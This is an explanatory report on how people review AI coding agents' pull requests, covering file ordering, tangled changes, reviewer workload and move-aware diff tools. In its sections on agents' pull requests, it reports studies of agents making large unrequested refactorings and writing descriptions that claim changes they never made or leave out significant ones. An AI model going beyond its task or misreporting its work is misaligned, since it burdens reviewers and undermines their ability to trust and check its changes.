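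A later bug fix is also weak evidence that a reviewer missed something. Suppose an agent raises a price in the museum's `tickets.py` on Monday, and on Thursday somebody corrects the receipt layout in the same file with the message "fix receipt". The method would count Monday's review as having missed a defect, even if the layout had been wrong for years. But if the program undercharges sixteen-year-olds and nobody notices, there is no bug fix for the method to count. More than half of the files in the sample counted as defective, which suggests that the method treats a lot of ordinary maintenance as bug fixes. The researchers caution that it doesn't show where a defect came from.

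The comparison between positions 1 and 30 also partly measures the size of the pull request, because only pull requests with at least 30 files have a file at position 30. Size made a bigger difference than position in the same data. The bug-fix rate was over 60% for pull requests with two or three files, 35% for those with ten, and over 59% for those with more than 20. The researchers suggest that about ten files give a reviewer enough context without being too much to read. But they didn't account for how complex the files were or how often they changed, so the lower rate at ten files could have another cause.

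The study's more useful result is that each additional file in a pull request lowered the odds of any given file getting a comment by about 8.7%. These reductions multiply, so ten more files would leave about 40% of the original odds (0.913¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). A file with a 50% chance of getting a comment in a small pull request would have about a 29% chance in one with ten more files.

Some of this drop may be harmless, because large pull requests often include many files with only a line or two changed, and the calculation didn't account for that. But some of it probably reflects reviewers' limited time.

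### Mistakes that span several places

A reader can find some mistakes, like the missing `break`, by looking at one place. Finding others, which researchers call delocalised defects, requires combining information from several places. For example, the museum's discount function began to return 0.2 while the gift shop's code was still written for 20, though each piece of code looked fine on its own.

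Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli tested in 2019 whether finding delocalised defects, which a reviewer can spot only by connecting separate parts of the code, depends on working memory, the limited information a person can keep in mind during a task. They measured the working memory of 50 people, mostly professional developers, who then reviewed one small change and two larger ones with planted defects. People with more working memory tended to find more of the delocalised defects, though the link was only moderate. For other defects, working memory made almost no difference. Participants were also better at finding defects in the small change than in the larger ones.

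An altered word in a moved block, like the one at Sketch, is hard to find for the same reason. The reviewer has to compare two distant copies and can't remember 60 lines of code word for word.

Listing files alphabetically can make this comparison harder. If the museum's `load_bookings` function moves from `tickets.py` to `agency.py`, the page shows the new copy first. The reviewer reads `continue` before seeing the `break` that it replaced, and may think they have already checked the function by the time they reach the deleted lines.

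Evidence from real reviews also suggests that mistakes spread over several places are harder to find. Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021), in *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, studied Chromium OS, an open-source operating system. They compared 516 reviews that caught a security defect with 374 that let one through. These are some of the largest differences:

| Kind of defect | Reviews that caught one | Reviews that missed one |
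|---|---|---|
| Calling a function known to be dangerous | 53 | 0 |
| Failing to release a resource, such as memory | 71 | 4 |
| Calculating something incorrectly, such as the size of a buffer | 65 | 17 |
| Failing to check input properly | 9 | 72 |
| Giving access to the wrong people or programs | 8 | 58 |
| Using a resource after releasing it | 3 | 62 |

Reviewers mostly caught defects they could recognise from a few lines, and mostly missed those that required running the code or understanding more of the program. They were also less likely to catch a defect when the change touched more directories.

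The table doesn't show how often reviewers miss each kind of defect, because the researchers selected the reviews by their outcome. They found the successful reviews by searching comments for security terms, and the others by tracing fixed security bugs back to the changes that had introduced them. The search terms included the names of several dangerous functions, so reviews that caught those functions were easy to find. If a reviewer missed a dangerous function that never caused a problem, the data might not include that review. The contrast is consistent with the experiment on working memory, but it is probably smaller than the table suggests.

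Paul and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that reviewers with more reviewing experience were more likely to miss a defect. This may be because experienced reviewers get the hardest changes or have too many reviews to do. Either way, sending every difficult change to the same senior person may not prevent missed defects.

### Do people look harder at code labelled as AI-written?

Many developers report being more careful with AI-written code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, and 65% reported less initial trust in AI-authored pull requests than in human ones. If they still had doubts at the end of a review, 44% would block an AI-authored change, compared with 19% for a human-authored one.

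In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners from 20 organisations as they reviewed four Python files. Labels marked some passages as written by an AI tool and gave the prompts that had supposedly produced them, but people had written all the code. The same passage was labelled for some participants and not for others, so the researchers could separate the effect of the label from the quality of the code.

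Participants spent longer looking at code labelled as AI-written. The label added about 15 seconds (60%) for a complex 25-line passage and about 5 seconds (a third) for a 6-line passage, but made almost no difference for the simplest passages. It didn't change how far participants' eyes jumped between resting points, which the researchers measured because short jumps suggest line-by-line reading and long ones suggest skimming. The researchers concluded that participants gave AI-labelled code more time but didn't read it more thoroughly, although many participants believed they had.

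It isn't clear whether the extra time would help reviewers find mistakes, because the researchers planted faults in the files but didn't score whether participants found them. The length of eye jumps is also an indirect measure of thoroughness, since a person who reads a passage twice at the same pace makes jumps of the same length. But time may matter. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* describes an earlier eye-tracking experiment in which people who spent longer on their first read through the code then found the defect faster.

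The label also included the prompt, which seven participants treated as a requirement. They checked the code against it, which they couldn't do for unlabelled code. Some of the extra time may therefore have come from this check rather than from distrust of AI. If so, showing reviewers the prompt might be more useful than warning them that an AI wrote the code.

Each file in the experiment was new, so there were no deleted lines and no earlier version to compare it with. The results therefore can't show whether people check a moved function against the original more carefully when they know an agent moved it.

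Other labels can also change how long people look at code without clearly improving their judgement. In *An Eye for Trust* (Yabesi, Amini and colleagues, 2026), 37 students reviewed six bug fixes, each labelled with its priority and its author's seniority. They spent an average of 449 seconds on high-priority fixes and 406 on low-priority ones. They judged 70% of the high-priority fixes correctly and 63% of the low-priority ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The author's seniority had no significant effect on time or accuracy. Although a figure caption mentions GitHub Copilot, the experiment didn't compare Copilot's code with code written by people.

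In an experiment summarised by Rahman, Alam and colleagues, Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers to accept or reject code revisions labelled as the work of a person or an AI. The label had no clear effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. This suggests that a team may gain more by asking agents for simpler changes than by labelling changes as AI-written.

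### Would another file order help?

Many reviewers go through files in the order listed, at least at first. Bacchelli (2022) reports in slides that reviewers started with the first file in more than half of reviews, and that almost 40% of their moves between files were to the next one in the list. Bouraffa, Brandt and colleagues (2025) found in *Not One to Rule Them All* that reviewers commented out of alphabetical order in 44.6% of 23,241 pull requests with at least two comments.

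The researchers then looked for other patterns in those out-of-order reviews, and found no single order that explained most of them. Reviewers commented on the files with the largest changes first in 20.6% of them, and on the files most similar to the pull request's description first in 17.6%. Where a pull request changed both tests and other code, 29% of the reviews covered the tests first. Some of these matches must be coincidences, because when there are only two files, the one order that isn't alphabetical will often fit another pattern.

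*Breaking the Alphabet Rethinking File Ordering in Code Review* (2026) surveyed 1,355 developers. Only 10.2% considered alphabetical file order optimal, and 63.9% were concerned that it might make them miss bugs or were unsure whether it might. Researchers have proposed several alternatives.

Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli argue in *On the Optimal Order of Reading Source Code Changes for Review* that alphabetical order leaves reviewers to work out how the parts of a change fit together. They propose placing connected parts next to each other, such as a function and the code that calls it. This should make it easier to find defects that span several parts of the code, because the reader has less to remember. For a moved block, a review site could show the old file immediately before the new one. The same researchers tested the order of changes in a 2019 experiment but couldn't establish whether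 it made reviews more efficient.

**Largest change first.** *Assessing the Impact of File Ordering Strategies on Code Review Process* (2023) compares largest-first order with alphabetical order in the history of IntelliJ IDEA, a code editor. According to Bouraffa and colleagues, largest-first order placed the files that needed the most attention nearer the top. This order could work badly for agents' changes, where the largest diff may be generated or moved code. In the museum's QR-code pull request, it would put the 1,690-line lock file first and the single line that requests a new library last.

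Bouraffa and colleagues also describe an experiment by Olewicki and colleagues with 29 expert reviewers. A model predicted which files would need comments or revisions, and the code review site moved those files up the list. Reviewers made 23% more comments than with the usual order and were somewhat better at identifying the files that needed work. This is the most encouraging result because people used the new order in actual reviews. But more comments don't necessarily mean fewer missed defects, and a model that learned from people's mistakes might be worse at predicting mistakes made by an AI agent.

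Spadini and colleagues compared reading the tests first with other review orders in an experiment with 93 developers, which Bouraffa and colleagues also summarise. Developers who read the tests first found the same proportion of defects in the main code as the others did, and more in the tests. Reading the tests first could be worthwhile when an agent has written both the code and the tests, since a faulty test can hide faulty code.

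Some file has to come last in any order, so reordering can shift reviewers' attention to the right files but doesn't increase the total. Reordering also depends on knowing which files are risky, and the Sketch change looked routine.

If a pull request has two reviewers, a site could show them the files in opposite orders, so that no file comes last for both. This would be easy to build and wouldn't require any prediction, but these studies didn't test it. Related files would be no farther apart than they are in alphabetical order.

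### Showing which files nobody has opened

Rahman, Codabux and Roy also propose indicators that show whether a reviewer has opened each file, marked it as reviewed or commented on it, with warnings when attention is concentrated in a few files. At present, a pull request with 30 comments may seem thoroughly reviewed even if all 30 are on two of its 12 files.

The researchers didn't test this idea. It would probably help with simple omissions, such as a long file that the page never loaded. But a reviewer can open a file without understanding it. In the experiment by Fregnan and colleagues, the first file was on screen for more than eight minutes on average, and 39% of the people who had the discount mistake in that file still missed it.

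Indicators could also give false reassurance. A busy reviewer might scroll to the bottom of each file just to clear the warnings, and a manager might then take a full row of ticks as proof of a careful review. It would be safer to treat unopened files as unreviewed without assuming that opened files were reviewed properly.

### Has anyone tested altered moved blocks?

None of these experiments tested whether reviewers notice a changed word in a moved block. The closest example is the missing `break` that 50 of the 106 participants found in the experiment by Fregnan and colleagues. That mistake was probably easier to find than the one at Sketch, because a `switch` case without a `break` often looks wrong on its own, while Sketch's `continue` did not. The participants also had only five short files to read, with no block moved between them.

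Researchers could run a fairly simple, direct test by giving developers a pull request that moves a 60-line function to another file and introduces a mistake by changing one word in it. One group would see an ordinary diff, and another would see a diff with moved lines in a different colour. A third group could review the same one-word change with the function left in place, to show how much harder the move makes the mistake to spot. Some participants in each group should get a version without the mistake, so the researchers could count false alarms.

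The researchers would then record who found the changed word, as Fregnan and colleagues did for their two mistakes. Fregnan and colleagues detected a fall from 61% to 36% with about 50 people in each group, so a test of moved blocks could detect a similar difference with groups of about that size.

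## What do agents' pull requests contain, and who reads them?

Agents' real pull requests can be much messier than the short, tidy changes that researchers prepared for the experiments on attention. In one open-source project, an agent asked to remove three lines of unused code produced 16,881 lines of changes across 89 files. *Refactoring Runaway* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives this as an extreme example of a tangled change, which mixes unrelated purposes such as a bug fix and a refactoring.

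### Refactoring that nobody requested

Tian and colleagues measured how often agents restructure (refactor) code when the task is only to fix a bug or add a feature. They used 128 such tasks from Java projects and checked by hand that none called for refactoring. For each task they collected patches (sets of changes) from three agent systems, each running 12 language models. After they discarded patches that were empty or didn't fit the code, 3,691 remained. They then used RefactoringMiner, a program that compares the code before and after each patch and lists the refactorings it recognises. They also ran it on the patches human developers had written for the same tasks.

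The agents refactored less than people did, despite the paper's title. At least one refactoring appeared in 21.43% of the agents' patches and 36.72% of the human ones. In about half of the cases where an agent refactored, the human patch for the same task did too, so the task may have needed it. In the rest, which make up 10.65% of all agent patches, only the agent refactored. The human rate is based on only 128 patches. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer agents may behave differently.

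Patches with a refactoring had 58% lower odds of compiling than patches without one, after controlling for task difficulty, patch size, model and agent system. One task was to let a method accept an extra value. The successful patches added a second version of the method and kept the original. A failed patch added the value to the original method, which the rest of the library still needed in its old form, so the code didn't compile.

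The researchers found no clear link between refactoring in general and whether a patch passed the benchmark's tests. But patches with refactorings that altered methods had much lower odds of passing, and those with refactorings that removed something, such as a parameter, had higher odds.

A failed build is a fairly small problem for a reviewer, because automated checks report it before anyone has to read the code. Unrequested refactoring probably burdens reviewers more by giving them extra code to read than by breaking builds.

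The researchers built a tool, RefUntangle, that gives a language model the task, the patch and the list of refactorings. The model classifies each refactoring as necessary or unnecessary for the task, and as safe or unsafe. It keeps those that are necessary and safe, repairs those that are necessary but unsafe, and removes the unnecessary ones. DeepSeek-V3.2 classified 46% of the refactorings as unnecessary, and Gemini 2.5 Pro classified 58% that way.

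The team then tried the tool on patches that had failed their task and that the model had marked for changes. With Gemini, the share that compiled rose from 18.9% to 47.0%, and 16 of the 370 patches solved the task after revision. With DeepSeek, the share rose from 19.8% to 29.6%, and 6 of 476 solved it. Some of this gain may come simply from letting another model try to fix a broken patch.

Telling the agent to keep its changes small takes less effort. In another project, an agent that only had to lengthen a timeout made far larger changes, and a developer replied, "Please limit the changes to absolute minimum."

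### Several tasks in one pull request

In *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025) classified 213 merged pull requests that developers made with Claude Code between February and April 2025, and 221 that developers in the same projects made without it. Of the Claude Code pull requests, 39.9% had more than one purpose, compared with 12.2% of the others.

Many of these combinations are harmless. The most common were a new feature with tests (9.0%), a refactoring with tests (7.7%) and a bug fix with tests (7.7%), and tests belong with the code they check. But at least 15% of the Claude Code pull requests had some other combination, more than the 12.2% of human pull requests that had any combination.

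Tian and colleagues found less tangling by agents than by people, and Watanabe and colleagues found more, because they counted different things. Tian's team counted only refactorings that the task didn't call for, while Watanabe's team counted every purpose, including those the developer had asked for. Developers may well ask for several changes in one prompt, since the agent does the typing. A more restrained agent wouldn't prevent that tangling, because the developer requested it.

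Agents' pull requests were longer than people's in one study but about the same length in another. In Watanabe's study, agents' pull requests added a median of 48 lines, against 24 for people's. Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, compared over 31,000 pull requests from five agents with about 6,000 from people and found medians of 90 and 88 changed lines, respectively.

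### Why tangled changes are hard to check

Suppose the museum takes 10% off for groups of ten or more, but a bug denies the discount to groups of exactly ten. The fix adds one character:

```
-    if len(group) > 10:
+    if len(group) >= 10:
```

An agent might also improve the variable names while it is there:

```
 def group_price(group):
-    t = 0
-    for v in group:
-        t += ticket_price(v.age)
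-    if len(group) > 10:
-        t = t * 0.9
-    return t
+    total = 0
+    for visitor in group:
+        total += ticket_price(visitor.age)
+    if len(group) >= 10:
+        total = total * 0.9
+    return total
```

The diff has grown from 2 marked lines to 12, so the reviewer has to look for the fix. A bigger problem is that the renamed variables and the fix need different checks. Renaming variables should leave every result the same, while the fix should change the price only for groups of ten.

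If the agent had changed `0.9` to `0.8` in a pull request meant only to rename variables, a reviewer would know the change was wrong, because renaming doesn't alter numbers. In the tangled version, a reviewer could mistake the new number for part of the fix, since both concern the group discount.

Tests also become harder to use. After a pure refactoring, all the old tests should still pass. After a tangled change, the reviewer has to work out whether a failing test has revealed a mistake or was written to match the old, buggy behavior and needs updating.

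*The effects of change decomposition on code review* describes a controlled experiment on splitting such changes. The researchers asked 12 professional developers and 16 students to review about 100 changed lines in a small Java game. The change gave one of the game's enemies new behaviour and moved a method from all the enemy classes into their shared parent class. Half the participants received both parts in one pull request, and the other half received a separate pull request for each part. The researchers had planted three mistakes.

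| | One tangled pull request | Two separate pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes found, out of a possible 42 | 20 | 17 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 |
| Median review time | 13 min 51 s | 12 min 39 s |

Only the difference in false alarms was statistically significant. One participant with the tangled version objected that only one class used a certain method, when the other enemy classes used it too.

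Splitting the change didn't help people find more mistakes, but with 14 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Also, 100 lines may be too few for tangling to do much harm. The paper also summarises an earlier study by Tao and Kim, in which students did review tasks better with untangled changes, in about the same time.

Reducing false alarms may matter more when the author is an agent, because an agent may change correct code to satisfy a mistaken comment that a person could dispute.

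### Does the description match the code?

A reviewer facing a tangled change often starts with its description, which the agent has usually written too. In Watanabe's study, agents' descriptions had a median length of 355 words, compared with 56 for people's. A long description can save the reviewer time if it is accurate.

Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, scored 23,247 descriptions from five agents. The score had three parts:

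- whether the description's length suited the amount of changed code (30%)
- whether the kinds of file it mentioned, such as tests, were among the changed files (40%)
- whether its wording fitted the type of task (30%)

By this measure, 1.7% of the pull requests had a serious mismatch. The rate ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot.

The true figure is probably higher. Two of the researchers read 600 pull requests themselves. The score had flagged only 55% of the mismatches they found, and about a quarter of its flags were false positives. Adjusting for both errors gives roughly 2.3%.

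The researchers also sorted 432 full or partial mismatches by type. In 45.4% the description claimed changes that the agent hadn't made, in 22.0% it left out significant changes, and in 18.8% it consisted of placeholder or generic text. Many of the false claims may be easy to spot. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that the diff isn't empty and to look for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it", which suggests some of these agents never finished.

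Omissions are more worrying, and they were the most common type among refactorings, at 40.5%. A reviewer who reads "rename variables for clarity" may skim the museum's diff and miss the new discount rule.

Projects accepted 28.3% of the mismatched pull requests and 80.0% of the rest. Copilot accounts for much of this gap, since it produced 234 of the 406 mismatches and projects accepted only 8 of those. For the other four agents together, the paper's figures give acceptance rates of about 62% for mismatched pull requests and 82% for the rest. Projects accepted these agents' mismatched pull requests either because the mismatch did no harm or because nobody noticed it.

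Even a perfect score on this measure wouldn't rule out a subtle error. For example, a description that called the Sketch change a code move would have been a suitable length, mentioned the right kinds of file and sounded like a refactoring.

Pham and Ghaleb found that agents were slightly better than people at describing single commits and slightly worse at summarising whole pull requests. They scored the summaries against the commit messages, not the code, so an agent's summary can still score well if it and the commit messages leave out the same change.

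### Who reviews agents' pull requests?

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found no recorded review for 61.38% of 33,596 agent-authored pull requests in GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars. To compare agents with people more fairly, they then looked only at repositories that had pull requests from both.

| | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
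|---|---|---|
| Number | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| Any recorded review | 71.08% | 65.48% |
| Only AI reviewers, as a share of those with a review | 57.63% | 52.93% |
| Only human reviewers, as a share of those with a review | 8.08% | 25.21% |
| Both, as a share of those with a review | 34.29% | 21.86% |
| At least one human reviewer, as a share of all | 30.1% | 30.8% |

The last row, calculated from the paper's counts, shows that people reviewed about three in ten pull requests in both groups, so the gap between 8.08% and 25.21% doesn't mean that they had largely stopped reviewing agents' work. When people reviewed an agent's pull request, an AI reviewer had also taken part 81% of the time, compared with 46% for pull requests written by people.

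People wrote fewer comments on agent-authored pull requests than on human-authored ones, and 25.92% of those comments were instructions to an agent, compared with 1.63% on human-authored ones. If we leave out these instructions and any commands to other automated tools, people wrote about 43 comments for every 100 agent-authored pull requests and 74 for every 100 human-authored ones.

These categories don't separate careful reviews from careless ones. The researchers' program counted a comment as an instruction if it contained an agent's name and a command such as "fix" or "run". Someone who writes "Copilot, fix the discount for groups of ten" has found a mistake, probably by reading the code. The remaining comments include thanks and "LGTM", short for "looks good to me".

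Such data also don't show whether someone read the code without submitting a review. A maintainer may read every line and then merge the change, and the person who gave the agent its task may have read the code in an editor before the pull request existed. About 84% of the 33,596 pull requests had no recorded review by a person, counting both those with no review at all and those reviewed only by AI. That is an upper limit on the share that nobody read, assuming everyone who submitted a review also read the code.

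Nachuma and Zibran (2026) found that, of the factors they examined, reviewers' engagement correlated most strongly with whether projects merged an agent's pull request. Larger changes were less likely to be merged. Engagement may help because reviewers get problems fixed, but reviewers may also engage mainly with pull requests they already expect to merge.

### What reviewers say they look for

Researchers can survey people about the reading they do without commenting, though people may not do what they report. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 people, who reported less trust in AI-authored pull requests. They also asked respondents what most often convinces them that they have checked enough to approve.

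| What convinces the reviewer | Human-authored | AI-authored |
|---|---|---|
| Tests that cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Their own reasoning through the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |

Overall, 61.1% of respondents said they needed more evidence for AI-authored changes. For these changes, they ranked running the code higher among the things they spend time on, and reading the description lower. "I don't trust LLM-generated evidence, only code," one wrote. That distrust is sensible if the same agent wrote the code, the tests and the description. But a reviewer who relies less on tests and more on reading the code also depends more on the diff, including how it handles moved blocks and renames.

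Unclear ownership was a main reason to stop and ask for more information for 29.3% of respondents when the author was an AI, compared with 14.6% when the author was a person. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports further answers from the same 239 people, so the two papers are not independent evidence. Many respondents now ask people who submit AI-written code to confirm that they understand it and will maintain it. Some respondents had also become blunter and put less effort into teaching, because they felt there was nobody to teach.

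In the same survey, 77.8% said they had more pull requests to review since AI-authored ones became common. Of the 200 people who described a change in how they work, 45.0% had started limiting what they would review, for example by asking for smaller changes or turning some away. One wrote, "I no longer review broad generated refactors in one pass."

### What happens when firms adopt agents?

The Harvard economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton studied review inside firms using data from Jellyfish, a company that sells analytics to engineering departments. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, summarises the November 2026 version of their paper, which covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms from January 2021 to August 2026. Because firms adopted coding agents at different times, Chen and Stratton could compare firms that had just adopted them with firms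 that hadn't yet.

| After a firm adopts coding agents | Change |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Completed tasks | +13.7% |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Wait for a reviewer | +59.9% |
| Time in active review | +58.5% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |

The increase in completed tasks was borderline significant, and bug reports per developer didn't change significantly. Although 79.1% of the firms had adopted AI review tools, people still did most of the reviewing.

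Woodruff, a programmer, concluded from the study that the typical firm responds to a large increase in code by reviewing it more carefully. A few days earlier, Woodruff had argued that most teams approve the code without reading it. Woodruff attributes the gap between the 35.7% increase in pull requests and the 13.7% increase in completed tasks to reviewers catching problems and sending code back.

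Reviewers probably catch problems, but the gap could have other causes. Developers may split the same task into more pull requests, or finished work may be waiting in the queue. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) also found that the gains from AI shrink between writing code and releasing it. They attribute this to the steps that people still carry out, of which review is only one.

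The data are also observational. Each firm chose when to adopt agents and may have changed other things at the same time, such as its staffing or deadlines. The comparison can account for differences between firms that stay constant, but not for everything that changes along with adoption. As Woodruff points out, firms that pay for analytics may also be better organised than most. The data also count bug reports rather than outages.

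### Do agents' changes get more scrutiny or less?

Studies that used other measures had mixed results. In *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0 (2025)*, pull requests from OpenAI's Codex closed about ten times faster than people's. Watanabe and colleagues found no significant difference in time to merge for Claude Code, with medians of 1.23 hours for the agent and 1.04 for people. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* summarises a study of 278,790 review conversations in which Zhong and colleagues counted 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code.

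The time a pull request stays open includes waiting and excludes any reading done before it was opened. A developer who checks Codex's work before opening a pull request, then merges it within a minute, may have been more careful than one who leaves a pull request open for a week. The Codex paper cautions that it is uncertain whether these pull requests got meaningful scrutiny.

The number of review rounds depends on the author as well as the reviewer. A poor first version needs more corrections, and an agent can answer a comment within minutes, so asking for one more correction takes the reviewer little effort. Chen and Stratton measured all the pull requests at a firm, including those that people wrote, so their figures describe how review changes across a whole organisation. The longer times they found may partly reflect longer queues. The increase in comments per change is better evidence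 of closer reading, although some of those comments may come from AI reviewers.

Most of these results can therefore be true together. In open-source projects, people seem to review agents' work about as often as other people's but write less about it. Inside firms, review takes longer after the firms adopt agents. Reviewers everywhere say they are more demanding, though participants in the eye-tracking experiment with AI labels believed they had read more thoroughly than their eye movements suggested.

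None of these measures counts the mistakes that reviewers missed. Chen and Stratton's bug reports come closest, but they cover only the mistakes that somebody noticed. Pham and Ghaleb found that later commits removed 7.33% of the functions and classes that agents had added, after a median of 3 days, and 4.10% of those that people had added, after a median of 34 days. This could be an indirect sign that reviewers let through code that the project didn't want. Pham and Ghaleb think the more likely reason is that agents write a lot of tests and documentation, which change quickly anyway.

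## Do diffs that recognise moves and refactorings help reviewers?

When an agent reorganises code, much of what a reviewer has to read is old code that has been moved or renamed. A structure-aware diff tries to pair each piece of old code with its new version, so the reviewer can concentrate on what differs. In one field experiment, such a tool cut the median number of lines to review for a moved function from 14.5 to 2. Developers liked it, but none of the studies cited here measured whether reviewers catch more mistakes with such a tool.

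Suppose an agent takes the calculation out of the museum's receipt function, puts it in a function of its own and renames the variable `t` to `total`. An ordinary line diff shows this:

```
 def print_receipt(group):
-    t = 0
+    total = group_total(group)
+    print("Total:", total)
+
+def group_total(group):
+    total = 0
     for visitor in group:
-        t += ticket_price(visitor.age)
-    if len(group) >= 10:
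-        t = t * 0.9
-    print("Total:", t)
+        total += ticket_price(visitor.age)
+    if len(group) > 10:
+        total = total * 0.9
+    return total
```

The diff marks 14 lines. In one of them, the agent miscopied `>=` as `>`, so groups of exactly ten lose their discount. A tool that recognised the new function and the new name could reduce the display to three rows.

| What changed | Old | New |
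|---|---|---|
| Extracted function | Part of `print_receipt` | `group_total` |
| Renamed variable | `t` | `total` |
| Edited condition | `len(group) >= 10` | `len(group) > 10` |

To produce this table, a tool has to match old code to new code. Some tools compare text, and others compare syntax trees, which represent a program as nested units such as functions, statements and expressions.

### Matching blocks of text

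*BDiff* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a text-based tool that recognises moved and copied blocks of two or more lines. It also recognises when single lines are deleted, added, updated, split or merged. The paper's first example is a commit to Black, a Python code formatter. The developer had moved a three-line block under one condition and copied it under another, but Git showed 4 deleted lines and 13 added ones.

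BDiff works in three steps:

1. **Collect possible matches.** BDiff starts from the deleted and added lines in Git's histogram diff. Within each hunk, it looks for lines that might be edited versions of each other. It then compares runs of deleted lines with runs of added lines throughout the file to find possible moves. For possible copies, it compares the added lines with the whole old file. Two lines in a block can match without being identical, if their similarity score is above 0.6.
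2. **Choose among them.** The same line often belongs to several possible matches. BDiff gives each match a cost and applies the Kuhn–Munkres algorithm, a standard method for finding the cheapest set of one-to-one pairings. It repeats this on any leftover pieces.
3. **Write the edit script.** Lines that still have no partner count as deleted or added.

The cost of matching a block is

edits / lines in the block + (1 − similarity of the surroundings) / 10 + distance moved / 100.

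A move counts as two edits and a copy as three, with an extra edit if the indentation or the text of a line has changed. For a 12-line block that moved intact, the first term is 2/12, or about 0.17. For a two-line block it is 1, so BDiff favours long blocks over short ones. If one of the 12 lines has changed, the first term rises only to 3/12, or 0.25, so BDiff will usually still report a single moved block with an edit inside it. This suits a reviewer if the display shows the edit.

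BDiff detects moves only within a single file, so it would not have matched the block in the Sketch outage, which moved between files. If the block had stayed in one file, BDiff should have shown the changed word, either as an edited line inside the moved block or as a gap between two moved blocks, depending on the similarity score of the old and new lines.

### Matching syntax trees

GumTree, which Falleri, Morandat and colleagues (2014), in *Fine-grained and Accurate Source Code Differencing*, introduced, compares syntax trees and includes moves in its edit scripts. Finding the shortest such script is impractical for large trees, so GumTree uses rules of thumb. On the museum's receipt function, they work roughly like this:

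1. Starting from the top of each tree, GumTree looks for the largest identical pieces. It finds `ticket_price(visitor.age)` and `len(group)`.
2. Working upwards from those pieces, it pairs the larger units that contain them. The two loops match because both contain the same price calculation.
3. It searches inside the paired units for smaller matches that it missed, such as `t` and `total`.
4. It turns the pairs into a list of insertions, deletions, updates and moves.

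Tree diffs can also distinguish whitespace changes that alter a program's structure from those that don't. In the museum's booking loop, removing four spaces before `save(booking)` took the statement out of the loop. A diff that ignores whitespace shows no change, but a tree diff can report that the statement moved from the loop to the surrounding function. Re-indenting a Java file leaves its syntax tree unchanged. A reviewer using a tree diff therefore doesn't have to switch between showing and hiding whitespace.

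The second step can go wrong when someone extracts a function. Most of the old `print_receipt` is now in `group_total`, so GumTree may match those two and show a rename, with the new `print_receipt` as an added function. Alikhanifard and Tsantalis (2024) found this error in a commit to Buck, a build tool from Facebook. GumTree showed `getAllPaths` as renamed to `getAllPathsWork`, but the developer had kept `getAllPaths` and extracted `getAllPathsWork` from it.

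The wrong match gave a shorter edit script than the right one, and GumTree favours short scripts. *ActRef* (2025), a tool that uses GumTree to detect refactorings in Python, has the same problem, so it can report a rename that didn't happen and miss the extraction of a large piece of code.

### Using refactorings to correct the matches

Alikhanifard and Tsantalis addressed this problem by extending RefactoringMiner, the program that Tian and colleagues used to find refactorings in agents' Java patches. It first pairs functions whose names and parameters haven't changed. In the museum's example (the same reasoning works in Python), it would pair the two versions of `print_receipt`. Several statements from the old version would be left over, and the new version has a call to a new function in their place. RefactoringMiner treats such a call as a sign that code was extracted, and compares the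 leftover statements with the body of the new function.

When two statements differ, it replaces parts of one with the corresponding parts of the other, such as `t` with `total`, and accepts the match only if the two texts become identical. It also checks that the replacements are consistent, so that `t` doesn't become `total` in one line and `price` in the next.

The program now has two sets of matches, one from comparing the trees of paired functions and one from the refactorings it detected. Where they conflict, the program uses the match from the refactoring. Alikhanifard and Tsantalis argue that the mechanics of a refactoring guarantee that its matches are correct, but this holds only if the program identified the refactoring correctly.

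RefactoringMiner also compares all the files in a commit together, so it can follow a method from one file to another, as at Sketch. It can match one piece of code with several others, which is necessary when a developer merges duplicated code into one function.

### How accurate are the matches?

Lu and colleagues report in their introduction that they tested BDiff on 2,997 real changes to Python, Java and XML files, but their counts for the three languages add up to 2,977. They measured size and speed on the 2,244 changes that every tool could process. Five working engineers and five graduate students also scored the output of all six tools on a sample of 300 changes.

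| Tool | Average number of edits | Average time | Average score out of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDiff | 9.2 | 0.085 s | 5.73 |
| ldiff, an older text-based tool | 12.9 | 3.8 s | 5.04 |
| Git with Myers' algorithm | 14.9 | 0.051 s | 4.61 |
| GPT-5-mini | 10.3 | 38 s | 4.13 |
| GumTree | 7.1 | 0.64 s | 4.09 |
| Qwen3-32B | 9.1 | 67 s | 1.53 |

BDiff's edit scripts were at least 28% smaller on average than those of the other text-based tools. GumTree's were smaller still, partly because it counts a whole new function as one edit, but the raters scored GumTree below plain Git, so a short script isn't always easy to read. The raters generally found BDiff's moved blocks intuitive, but three preferred Git for some complicated changes in which moves and copies overlapped.

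These scores are encouraging for BDiff, but they measure how clear its output seemed to people who were not looking for mistakes. The raters also knew what the developer had intended because they had each change's commit message, whereas a reviewer of an agent's work can't assume that the message is right.

To measure accuracy, the researchers generated 3,000 artificial changes, so they knew every edit. BDiff identified 95.3% of individual edits and reproduced the whole edit script in 82.4% of cases. For moved blocks alone the rate was about 83%, and files with several similar passages caused many of the errors. The test favoured BDiff because the artificial changes used the same kinds of edit and the same settings as the tool. The 95.3% figure also doesn't account for false reports, such as a move that never happened.

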